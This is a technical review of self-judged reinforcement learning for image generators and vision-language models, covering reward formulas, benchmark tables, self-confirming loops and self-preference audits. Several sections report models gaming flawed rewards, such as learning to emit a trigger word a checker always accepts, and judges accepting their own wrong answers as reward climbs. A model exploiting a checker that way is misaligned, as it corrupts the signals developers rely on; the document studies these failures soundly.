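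For the other two methods, suppose each word is one token and a correct picture gives the seven words hypothetical probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. GvU's reward is the seventh root of their product, about 0.55. If the third cup lowers the probability of "two" from 0.4 to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the reward falls to 0.45. Self-SpectraReward would score the correct picture −0.59 and the wrong one −0.79, assuming a start marker precedes the prompt so that the formula includes the first word.

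GRPO rescales these small differences. If one image in four has two cups and the others have three, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, the same as in the ladybird example with an answer key. The signal is weaker in a long prompt, where "two" is one word among seventy and small variations in the scores of the other sixty-nine can outweigh it. To counter this, Huang and colleagues tried standardising each token's score separately, but it didn't help consistently.

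Reading the prompt back can also miss errors involving things that the prompt doesn't mention. An extra bottle in the corner of the image may not make "two red cups left of a plate" any less probable. Huang and colleagues describe the opposite error, where the image lacks something the prompt only implies. "Hot coffee" implies steam, but leaving out the steam may barely affect the reward.

### Is the model's own judge really better?

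The best evidence for a well-matched self-judge comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL on the same kind of reward from different judges.

| Judge | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, pretrained only | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
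| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL itself | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Training BAGEL with its own understanding branch as judge gave better results on all three tests than using a judge with 235 billion parameters. Its own branch gave the best result on GenEval and came a close second to Qwen3-VL-30B on the other two. The results were partly similar for OmniGen2, another unified model, whose understanding branch has 3 billion parameters. OmniGen2's average over four tests rose from 79.70 to 83.72 with Qwen3-VL-30B as judge and to 84.85 with its own branch, although each judge led to the higher score on two of the tests.

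A small self-judge can do as well as a much larger outside judge, which would save a lot of computing. It is much less certain that the match between the branches is the reason. The self-judge leads the best outside judge by 0.8 points on GenEval, and the table gives one score per judge, with no spread across repeated runs. The reward also measures something close to captioning ability, and a judge can be good at that without being connected to the generator. The pretrained Gemma model beat its instruction-tuned version on two of the three tests and tied on the third, which Huang and colleagues attribute to pretraining on captions. The same explanation might apply to BAGEL.

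Another experiment supports the matching claim more directly. BAGEL has one vision encoder for understanding and another for generation, and by default Self-SpectraReward gives the judge the features from both. Without the generation features, the GenEval score falls from 89.5 to 87.8, level with the score when Qwen3-VL-8B is the judge. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from access to the generator's own representation of the image, which no outside judge has. But the score on long TIIF-Bench prompts rises slightly without those features, from 84.3 to 84.7.

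The judge's task also matters much more than the choice of judge. Huang and colleagues compared reading the prompt back with two more obvious rewards, apparently using BAGEL as the judge each time. Asking for a score from 1 to 5 lowered GenEval from 84.0 to 77.7. Asking whether the image showed the prompt, and using the probability of "yes" as the reward, lowered it to 83.1. Both rewards lowered the score even though the judge was well matched to the generator. The training algorithm matters too. With a reward based on breaking the prompt into questions, replacing their earlier algorithm with the new one raised GenEval from 85.0 to 88.0. Switching to Self-SpectraReward then added half as much.

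Jin and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. On T2I-CompBench, SRUM scored 88.37 with BAGEL as its own judge, 88.01 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 87.52 with a 7-billion-parameter one. UnifiedReward, an outside reward model, reached 85.15. Removing the layout score from the 32-billion-parameter judge lowered the result by about 2.5 points, while using that judge instead of BAGEL lowered it by less than 0.4. Jin and colleagues, too, credit the design of the reward, which scores regions and layout separately.

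The likelihood reward doesn't always help, either. Zhou, Gan and Wang (2026), in *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models*, retrained Janus-Pro-1B with SUDER, an earlier method that rewards each branch according to the probability the other assigns to the original input. The GenEval score went from 74.4 to 74.3, and the average understanding score fell from 56.9 to 56.3. This was one run of a competing method on a small model. They report using the same scoring functions for every method they trained, so it's unclear how closely the run followed SUDER's own reward.

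### Tests that don't depend on the judge

A rise in self-reward doesn't prove that the images improved, because the understanding branch may share the generator's weaknesses. The benchmarks differ in how well they guard against this. GenEval uses automatic object detectors, which share no weights with the trained model and check specific facts about the picture. GPT-4.1 scores GenEval++ and, in Huang and colleagues' tests, TIIF-Bench. It is also separate from the trained model, but like the understanding branch, it is a neural network interpreting the picture and may make some of the same mistakes.

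Qwen models scored SRUM's main results. Jin and colleagues report smaller gains on older metrics that don't normally use these models, between 1.3 and 3.3 points for BAGEL without written reasoning. They argue that the older metrics miss fine distinctions, which may be true. But they name Qwen models as the evaluator for all their generation benchmarks, so even their GenEval scores may not come from object detectors. They also found that BAGEL's scores correlated better with the final evaluator's than an outside judge's did, at 0.58 against 0.43. The final evaluator is also a Qwen model, so the correlation measures agreement with another network, not with people.

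The other two methods' results on GenEval are therefore the most convincing part of the case. Self-SpectraReward raised BAGEL's GenEval counting score from 74.1 to 84.4, and GvU raised X-Omni's from 0.60 to 0.74. These gains are too large to attribute to a model overrating its own images, so the understanding branches must have detected many errors in the generators' output.

Self-judgement can't correct an error that the judge doesn't detect. Suppose that BAGEL's understanding branch mistakes two overlapping cups for one, and so counts two cups in a picture of three. The probability of "two" stays at 0.4, GvU's formula gives the wrong image the same 0.55 as the right one, and the generator learns nothing about number from the comparison. If the branch instead gives "two" a slightly higher probability, 0.5, when it sees three cups, the wrong image scores 0.57. In a group with one correct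 image and three wrong ones, the correct image then gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. SRUM's cached scores, which come from a frozen judge, would contain the same mistake.

GenEval's detectors could expose such an error, but only if someone checks the category scores as well as the average. On GenEval++, GvU raised X-Omni's overall score by 43%, but the model's score on counting-only prompts fell from 0.500 to 0.400. The scores move in steps of 0.025, which suggests about 40 images per category, so the drop is about four images and may be due to chance.

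Huang and colleagues expect the understanding branch to suit the generator because the two share pretraining data and components, but these are equally good reasons to expect both to make the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues accept that the reward may inherit the judge's visual misjudgements, and they recommend human evaluation before anyone releases a model trained this way. Chen and Pan's experiments on two other unified models, Scale-RAE and Show-o2, justify this caution, since self-reward rose while outside measures of quality fell.

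## The case against: how a shared error gets rewarded

Critics of self-judgement argue that a model's mistakes in answering and in judging often have the same cause, so training rewards wrong answers. For example, suppose a vision-language model is asked eight times how many cups are in a photograph. There are seven, one half hidden behind a teapot, and the model answers 7 three times and 6 five times. The same model then judges these answers. If it overlooks the half-hidden cup again, it will tend to accept 6 and reject 7.

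### When the right answer scores below average

Let *p* be the share of the group's answers that are right, and let *t* and *f* be the judge's true and false acceptance rates on this one question. A right answer earns *t* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so the expected mean of the group is:

mean = p·t + (1 − p)·f

GRPO compares each answer with that mean. For a right answer, the expected difference is:

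t − [p·t + (1 − p)·f] = (1 − p)(t − f)

For a wrong answer it is −p(t − f). Both signs depend only on whether *t* is larger than *f*. With three right answers out of eight, *p* is 0.375, and two invented judges give these results:

| Judge | t | f | Group mean | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually overlooks the hidden cup | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.725 | −0.125 | +0.075 |
| Usually notices it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4875 | +0.3125 | −0.1875 |

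The judge that overlooks the cup accepts most of the right answers but an even larger share of the wrong ones, so each update makes 7, the right answer, less likely and 6 more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the size of the updates but not their direction.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same result for GRPO and used it to predict how *p* changes during training:

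rate of change of p = η · (t − f)/σ · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. (They define *p* as the share of wrong answers, but the last term is the same either way.) They tested the prediction by training a text-only model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python while randomly flipping some of its rewards. Accuracy rose when *t* − *f* was positive and fell when it was negative. This confirms the arithmetic for artificial errors, but doesn't show how often a real self-judge has an *f* above its *t*.

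### A good average can hide a bad question

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy over a whole test set, which can hide the questions where it fails. A judge might have a *t* of 0.95 and an *f* of 0.1 on nine questions, but a *t* of 0.6 and an *f* of 0.8 on the cups question. Its averages over the ten questions would be 0.915 and 0.17, which look excellent, but training would still teach the model to answer 6 on the cups question.

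Real rates do vary this much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, most of them text-only. In one study, a verifier working without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Its *t* was therefore about 0.99 on the easiest problems and 0.51 on the hardest, where an *f* above 0.51 would reverse the update. Its overall *f* also rose from 0.32 with a weaker generator to 0.83 with a stronger one, though this doesn't prove that *f* would rise in the same way as a single generator improves during training.

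Knowing the average error rates may not help much either. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a text-only study, used model-written answers as training labels after checking that they were wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, a method that corrects the update for known error rates failed on such labels even when it had the true rates.

Even on a single question, *f* is an average over different kinds of wrong answer. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts 90% of them. Of the 40 wrong answers, it rejects 38 and accepts two that contain a feature it overrates. Then *f* is only 0.05 and the group mean is 0.56. Right answers get +0.34 on average, but the two accepted wrong answers each get +0.44, so training reinforces them more strongly than the average right answer. As they become more common, *f* rises.

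In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such a flaw into a checker for arithmetic problems. The checker was accurate except that it accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", text-only models learned to write Python-like code that they couldn't run, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi give the resulting accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it and mostly kept reasoning properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues stress that training can collapse even when the false acceptance rate starts very low.

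Their checker was a program, but the result also matters for self-judgement because a model judging itself may overrate some feature that its outputs already have.

### When the judge follows the generator's confidence

The argument is much stronger if *f* rises with the generator's confidence. A network that gives 6 a high probability when it answers may also be more likely to accept 6 when it judges. An invented rule illustrates the loop, with *t* fixed at 0.7 and *f* equal to 1 − *p*, the share of answers that contain the mistake.

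| Share right, p | f | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.08 | +0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.18 | +0.02 | 0.88 |

The tipping point is a 0.3 share of right answers. Above it, right answers become more common, which lowers *f* and helps them further. Below it, the mistake becomes more common, which raises *f* and makes the judge even worse at telling the two apart. The cups example starts at 0.375, just above the tipping point. With one fewer right answer in eight, it would have started at 0.25, and training would have made the mistake more common.

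Someone tracking only the average reward would miss the problem, because the reward climbs from 0.70 to 0.88 as the share of right answers falls from three in ten to one in ten. Under this rule, a model that always answered 6 would earn 1.0, while one that always answered 7 would earn only 0.7.

Majority voting has an even sharper tipping point, which comes when a mistake becomes the most common answer. In the cups example, right answers score 0.625 below the mean reward and wrong ones 0.375 above it. The softer version's rewards are closer together, at 3/8 for 7 and 5/8 for 6. After GRPO standardises the rewards, though, both methods give advantages of −1.29 for 7 and +0.77 for 6, because the group contains only two different answers.

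Gupta and Joshi describe text-only training runs that fit this account. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another, the accuracy of the sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose.

### Three measures of a faulty reward

Tan and colleagues call this process a self-confirming loop and define three measures for studying it. They compare the reward used in training, *r*, with the reward a correct answer key would give, *r\**.

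Reward noise is the average size of the error, |r − r\*|, over the group. It is 0 when every reward is right and 1 when every reward is the reverse of what it should be.

Policy–reward coupling measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own preferences. It is 1 minus the average of |r − r̃|, where r is the reward an answer receives and r̃ is the reward it would receive if it were scored using only samples from the policy that produced it, for example by majority vote.

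The third measure is the skew between over-reward of wrong answers and under-reward of right ones. Tan and colleagues divide the total under-reward by the total over-reward, then subtract p/(1 − p), the ratio expected if errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers. A negative result means the reward leans towards over-reward.

The eight answers about cups give these expected values, with r̃ taken from the majority vote:

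| Reward | Noise | Coupling | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Judge that usually overlooks the cup | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.3 |
| Judge that usually notices it | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.2 |

Noise equals coupling in every row because the vote is wrong about all eight answers, so any agreement with it is an error. If the vote were right, agreement would make the reward more accurate. The vote is the worst of the three rewards, but its skew is zero because it reverses the reward for every answer, right or wrong. The skew therefore has to be read alongside the noise.

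### Changing one fault at a time

In ordinary self-rewarded training, all three measures change together. To separate them, Tan and colleagues generated 375,000 arithmetic problems with known answers and used them to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a text-only model. They started with correct rewards and flipped some at random to set the noise, then flipped rewards unevenly to create a skew, and finally tied the rewards to the policy's current predictions to control the coupling.

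More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. Coupling helped when the model's most common answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. At the same noise level, errors that depended on the policy did much more harm than errors that didn't. This supports the critics' main point, because a self-judge's errors are likely to depend on the policy.

Over-reward also did more damage than under-reward at the same level of noise. The formula (1 − p)(t − f) doesn't predict this, since raising *f* by 0.1 reduces *t* − *f* by as much as lowering *t* by 0.1. Rad and colleagues found a similar difference in their Python experiments. With *t* − *f* fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

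A likely reason is that the formula compares right answers with wrong ones, but some groups contain no right answers. If five answers are 6 and three are 5, and both are wrong, the judge has no right answer to reject, but it can still reinforce 6 by accepting it.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much harm each kind of error does in real self-rewarded training. They used majority voting on the arithmetic problems and corrected some of the rewards with the answer key during training.

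| Correction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false acceptances | 66.6% |
| 30% of false acceptances | 75.4% |
| 50% of false acceptances | 83.1% |
| All false acceptances | 96.0% |
| All false rejections | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the false acceptances worked slightly better than correcting every false rejection. The comparison isn't quite fair, because false acceptances made up most of the noise, so 30% of them may be a large number of corrections. The 96.0% result is more informative, because the model reached it by learning only from questions where its majority answer was right. When the majority is wrong, removing the false acceptances leaves every answer with a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from that question. The votes therefore contained plenty of useful information, but the voting reward couldn't distinguish right majorities from wrong ones.

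### Verdicts compared with votes

A model asked to judge its own answers might catch a mistake that most of them share, which a majority vote can't do. Tan and colleagues compared the two as rewards in five text-only settings. The scores are average accuracies in per cent.

| Model and test | Untrained | Correct labels | Votes | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 41.5 | 93.2 | 57.4 | 48.3 |
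| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 30.7 | 70.2 | 48.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 25.7 | 38.9 | 33.0 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics | 13.5 | 17.3 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions from 14 subjects | 48.7 | 56.4 | 54.1 | 52.8 |

Verdicts did worse than votes every time, and on competition mathematics they left both models worse than before training. Tan and colleagues found that verdicts followed the policy's preferences less closely overall but could still follow them closely on wrong answers, where this does most harm. (Their own remedy pools the votes of several policies.)

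Training on votes had a different drawback. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose to 57.4%, but the share of problems the model got right at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. Many right answers that began as a minority had disappeared altogether. The 57.4% and 60.2% figures are so close that the trained model must have been getting most problems either almost always right or almost always wrong, as a tipping point would produce.

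Training on verdicts preserved more of them. The same figure was 70.6% for Qwen. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell only from 80.2% to 77.3%, compared with 54.4% after training on votes. A judge can reward a right answer even when it is too rare to win a vote.

The results for vision-language models are less dramatic. In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) trained BAGEL-7B on unlabelled questions from 17 image benchmarks, and the average gains were very small. A reward based on the model's own verdicts improved its scores by an average of 0.87% relative to their starting values, while three rewards based on agreement among answers improved them by between 0.59% and 2.07%.

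Kaya and colleagues propose a different method, in which the model invents a similar question, chooses the answer, and only then produces an image to match. The method gained 7.20%. However, the same model also checks that the image fits the answer, so a shared error could still enter at that stage.

Small gains may also overstate what a model has learned. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed vision-language models trained on agreement and found that most of their apparent corrections changed only the form of the answer. More answers matched the expected wording exactly, but slightly fewer contained the right answer. Many of the original errors came from failing to use the image and the question together, and training on agreement could preserve those errors.

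### What a self-judge adds to an old problem

A judge can mislead a policy even if the two don't share weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a fixed, imperfect reward model. The experiments used only text. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues used its preferences to train other reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of these smaller models at a time. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the 6-billion-parameter model's score rose at first and later fell.

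For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the score from the 6-billion-parameter model:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The coefficient α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger imitations had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before its score fell.

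Gao and colleagues argue that purely random errors in the reward couldn't explain the fall in quality. Under simple assumptions, such errors would waste some of the training, but quality would still rise with the reward. The fall probably came from outputs unlike those the imitation had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the imitation might keep rewarding length well after extra length had stopped helping.

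More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which also used text-only models, found that the safe KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would only about double it.

A self-judge makes this problem worse because the damage can start sooner. With a separate reward model, quality usually improves at first and falls later, as the policy drifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates. A model that shares an error with its judge already produces such outputs. Five of the eight answers about the cups contained the mistake before training began, so the model can get worse on that question from the first update.

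The other difference is that a shared judge changes with the policy, so its error rates may change too. Replacing the judge during training can help if the new one has learned from new evidence. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into *k* rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh human feedback for each, would raise the final score by β·d·log k. An updated self-judge has learned from the rewards it gave, including those for answering 6, and not from fresh human feedback.

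## Do models accept their own errors more readily than others' errors?

The loop that critics describe starts only if a model accepts its own mistakes. Detailed evidence on how often this happens with images comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an audit called VeriMap on six small open-weight vision-language models, using five datasets of questions about medical images, for a total of 30 model-dataset combinations.

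### How often the models accept wrong answers

Each model first answered the questions. The same model then received the image, the question and its answer in a fresh context, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". It didn't see the reference answer, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer was its own. A language model checked whether each answer was right by comparing it with the reference, and a human expert agreed with this marking on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

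On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers (*f* = 0.71), ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Balanced accuracy, the mean of *t* and 1 − *f*, averaged 55.2%, which implies that the models accepted about 81% of the right answers (*t* ≈ 0.81), only about 0.10 more than *f*. Training favours right answers only where *t* exceeds *f*, so a reward based on these verdicts would favour them on average, but weakly. Because the average gap is so small, the reward could easily favour wrong answers on many questions.

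Some of this is a general tendency to accept answers. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted one answer and a different answer was also available. When they asked it to judge the other answer too, it accepted both in 73% of cases. In 68 of the 255 cases, the two answers were "yes" and "no", and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of them.

### Separating self-preference from leniency

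A judge that accepts nearly everything will accept its own errors too, so the 71.0% figure doesn't show that a model favours itself. To test for that, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

An invented example with two models shows the effect being tested. Model A accepts 80% of its own errors and 70% of model B's. Model B accepts 50% of its own errors and 40% of A's. A is the more lenient judge, but each model also accepts its own errors 10 percentage points more often than the other's.

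With six models, a logistic regression can separate a judge's tendency to accept its own errors from its general leniency and from how convincing the answering model's errors are in general. The regression predicts whether a judge will accept a wrong answer. It has a term for each of the two general effects, plus a term for each judge that applies only when it is judging its own answer. It also allows for differences between datasets, questions and individual answers, and for some questions being harder for particular judges.

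The result is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when the answer is the judge's own. The odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. All six ratios were well above 1, from 2.32 to 8.53, and each was statistically significant (p < 0.001). If a judge would accept half of some set of errors from other models, a ratio of 2.32 means it would accept about 70% of comparable errors of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it would accept about 90%.

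On medical images, these models accept their own errors more readily than others' errors. Jin and colleagues suggest shared blind spots or a familiar style of answer, but don't claim to know why. The effect may also arise because a model often gets a question wrong when it can't read that kind of image, and then it can't check any answer to that question. The regression's term for each pairing of judge and question should account for some of this, though perhaps not all.

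A model that favours its own answers may accept more of both its right and its wrong ones. If both acceptance rates rise equally, the gap between them stays the same and the reward is no worse for training. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on 1,200 answers, half of them right. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models', after adjustment.

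| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors | Own answers, when wrong | Own answers, when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | +14.0 | +13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | +36.0 | +10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | +5.8 | +12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | +13.0 | +14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | +18.7 | +4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | +18.1 | +8.1 |
| Average | | +17.6 | +10.5 |

Models favoured their own answers whether these were right or wrong, but by 7.1 points more when they were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). That would be a serious loss for a judge whose *t* and *f* are only about 10 points apart. However, this evidence is much weaker than the odds ratios. Without Gemma-4, the average difference falls to 3.3 points, and no single model's result was significant after correction for multiple tests. Phi-4 and MedGemma favoured their right answers more than their wrong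 ones, though MedGemma did so only slightly and has the highest odds ratio of all the models.

### Why looking again finds so little

Grading an answer about an image may be no easier than producing it, because the judge has to find the same small detail that the generator misread.

Jin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the false acceptances. The first was that the judge hardly uses the image. They replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and type of task, then asked for the verdict again. If the judge had accepted wrong answers because it hardly used the image, the false acceptances should have stayed the same more often than the true ones. Instead, 66.4% of the false acceptances and 70.4% of the true ones stayed the same (74.3% and 79.6% in a smaller sample in the appendix). Changing the image did affect the verdicts, but it removed false and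 true acceptances at nearly the same rate. The test is imperfect because a very similar scan may show the same disease.

Showing the judge where to look didn't reliably help either. On images with expert-drawn boxes, marking the relevant region or cropping to it made the judge reject more correct and incorrect answers alike, without clearly improving its ability to tell them apart.

To test whether the judge was merely swayed by seeing a proposed answer, Jin and colleagues hid the answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. The appendix gives this figure as 75.7% and reports that only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. This is probably the best evidence for shared errors in the audit, because the model arrived at the same mistake without seeing its first answer. Comparing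 two of the model's own attempts will therefore often fail to expose an error.

In the last test, a model answered, judged its answer, and received its verdict and explanation before trying again, for five turns. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that began wrong were still wrong at the end but accepted by the model, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

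This resembles the self-confirming loop, but it isn't reinforcement learning because Jin and colleagues changed the text that the models received without updating their weights. The audit therefore measures the errors a self-reward would contain, but not the effects of training on it.

Medical images may also be an unusually hard case. For the five models tested, false acceptance (*f*) was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on samples from two general-image benchmarks than on the medical ones. These results don't include *t*, which could also differ, or compare a model's own errors with other models' errors.

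### MirageCheck: the same judge with a narrower question

In one small experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five models whether proposed answers about the position of a box on a medical image were correct. The models judged correctly in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 44% when given a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57% when given the coordinate that distinguished the proposed answer from the alternative.

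MirageCheck, the proposed remedy, tries to get the model to find that deciding fact itself. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer, to produce a competing answer. Three steps follow, each in a fresh context.

1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. If the answers were 6 cups and 7 cups, it might ask for the position of every cup, including any that is partly hidden.
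2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and that question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and chooses the one that the observation supports. If it chooses the rival, MirageCheck withdraws the original acceptance.

The rival only determines what the model should look for and does not count as a vote. The model has to look before it is shown which answers are being compared.

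MirageCheck cut false acceptance to 44.8%, 26 points below plain checking and 14.6 points below the best competing method, which has the model describe the relevant evidence before it sees the proposed answer. Another table in the paper implies that MirageCheck beat that method by 19.4 points. MirageCheck can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it also rejects some right answers. Its balanced accuracy implies that *t* fell from about 0.81 to 0.64, but the gap between *t* and *f* still roughly doubled, from 0.10 to 0.20.

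Greater strictness can't explain MirageCheck's gain in balanced accuracy. On one dataset, Jin and colleagues found that MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3%. Withdrawing an acceptance whenever solving the problem again gave a different answer raised it to only 58.2%. On another dataset, leaving out the Contrast step raised false acceptance from 53.0% to 72.4%.

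The same weights therefore contain more useful information than a plain verdict shows, which supports the case for self-judgement. However, MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, and the improved judge still accepts nearly half of the wrong answers. In the five-turn loop, MirageCheck kept accuracy at 41.3%, so it prevented the decline but did not improve the models. The study did not use it as a training reward.

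### Checking across model families

Text-only studies give more evidence on how the relationship between generator and judge affects *f*, because they cover many more pairs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each judge checked its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families.

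Their main measure, verifier gain, estimates how much accuracy would improve if a developer kept sampling answers until the judge accepted one. With *p* as the share of answers that are right:

gain = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f) − p

The gain is positive only when *t* exceeds *f*, just as in training. The invented verifier in the opening section accepted 54 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted answers were right, a gain of 24 points over the policy's 60%. VeriMap's average rates, with about 41% of first answers right, give a gain of about 3 points. MirageCheck's rates give a gain of about 9 points.

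Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when models checked themselves, somewhat larger when they checked models from the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Being better at solving problems didn't help a model check itself. Better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers, though slightly fewer from other families. Across different pairs of models, *f* also rose with the similarity of the two models' written solutions.

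Differences in strength between models complicate this comparison. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to text-only questions and found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. In their result described in the last section, *f* rose from 0.32 to 0.83 when Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen3-32B instead of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern held for nearly every judge, on mathematics, knowledge questions and reasoning in ordinary language. To compare the generators fairly, they used only problems on which every generator had made at least one error.

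They traced the effect to the kind of error. Weak models contradict themselves, make arithmetic slips or fail to give a final answer. Strong models do this less often. They tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it, so a judge that looks for inconsistencies will find none.

This offers another explanation for part of what Lu and colleagues found. When a model checks itself, a stronger judge always checks a stronger generator, so *f* could rise without any partiality, because the errors are harder to spot. VeriMap's regression is better protected against this problem because it has a separate term for how convincing each model's errors are to all judges.

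Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites a cleaner test called *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). On average, 14 open text-only models missed 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. Because the test held the errors constant, model strength can't explain the difference.

Lu and colleagues also compared two Qwen families before and after reasoning training with GRPO. After training, the models were much better at solving problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. They also became better at checking other families' answers. The reward in that training wasn't self-judgement, so *f* can rise even when a model isn't rewarded by its own judgements. One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they write, so the errors that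 remain have already passed one check by the same model. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Gains were also higher in mathematics and logic, where a judge can test a solution against the rules, than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Recognising a disease on a scan or a half-hidden cup in a photograph is probably more like answering a factual question, and VeriMap's re-solving test supports this.

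### Why repeated checks stop helping

If one check is unreliable, a developer might run several and reward an answer only when it passes them all. This works well if each check has an independent chance of catching an error, but not if the same judge misses the same errors every time.

Suppose that a judge always accepts 40% of a model's wrong answers and accepts each of the others half the time. A single check passes 40% + 30%, or 70%, of the wrong answers, which is close to VeriMap's average. If an answer must pass five checks, the 40% still get through, along with 60% × 0.5⁵, or about 2% of all wrong answers, from the other group, for a total of 42%. Someone who knew only the 70% figure and assumed that the checks were independent would expect 0.7⁵, or 17%, to pass.

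| Checks passed | Wrong answers still accepted | Expected if independent | Share of survivors that the judge never catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| 2 | 55% | 49% | 73% |
| 3 | 48% | 34% | 84% |
| 5 | 42% | 17% | 96% |
| 10 | 40% | 3% | almost 100% |

The last column shows why additional checks eventually stop helping. Each check removes errors that the judge can sometimes detect, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it can't detect.

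In Han's general theory, each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, and the share of wrong answers that pass *k* checks is the average of αᵏ. Unless α is the same for every error, each further check adds less evidence than the one before. If some errors always pass, they limit the total evidence that repeated checks can provide. In the example, assuming that right answers always pass, the odds that an accepted answer is right can rise by a factor of at most 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, however many checks the developer runs.

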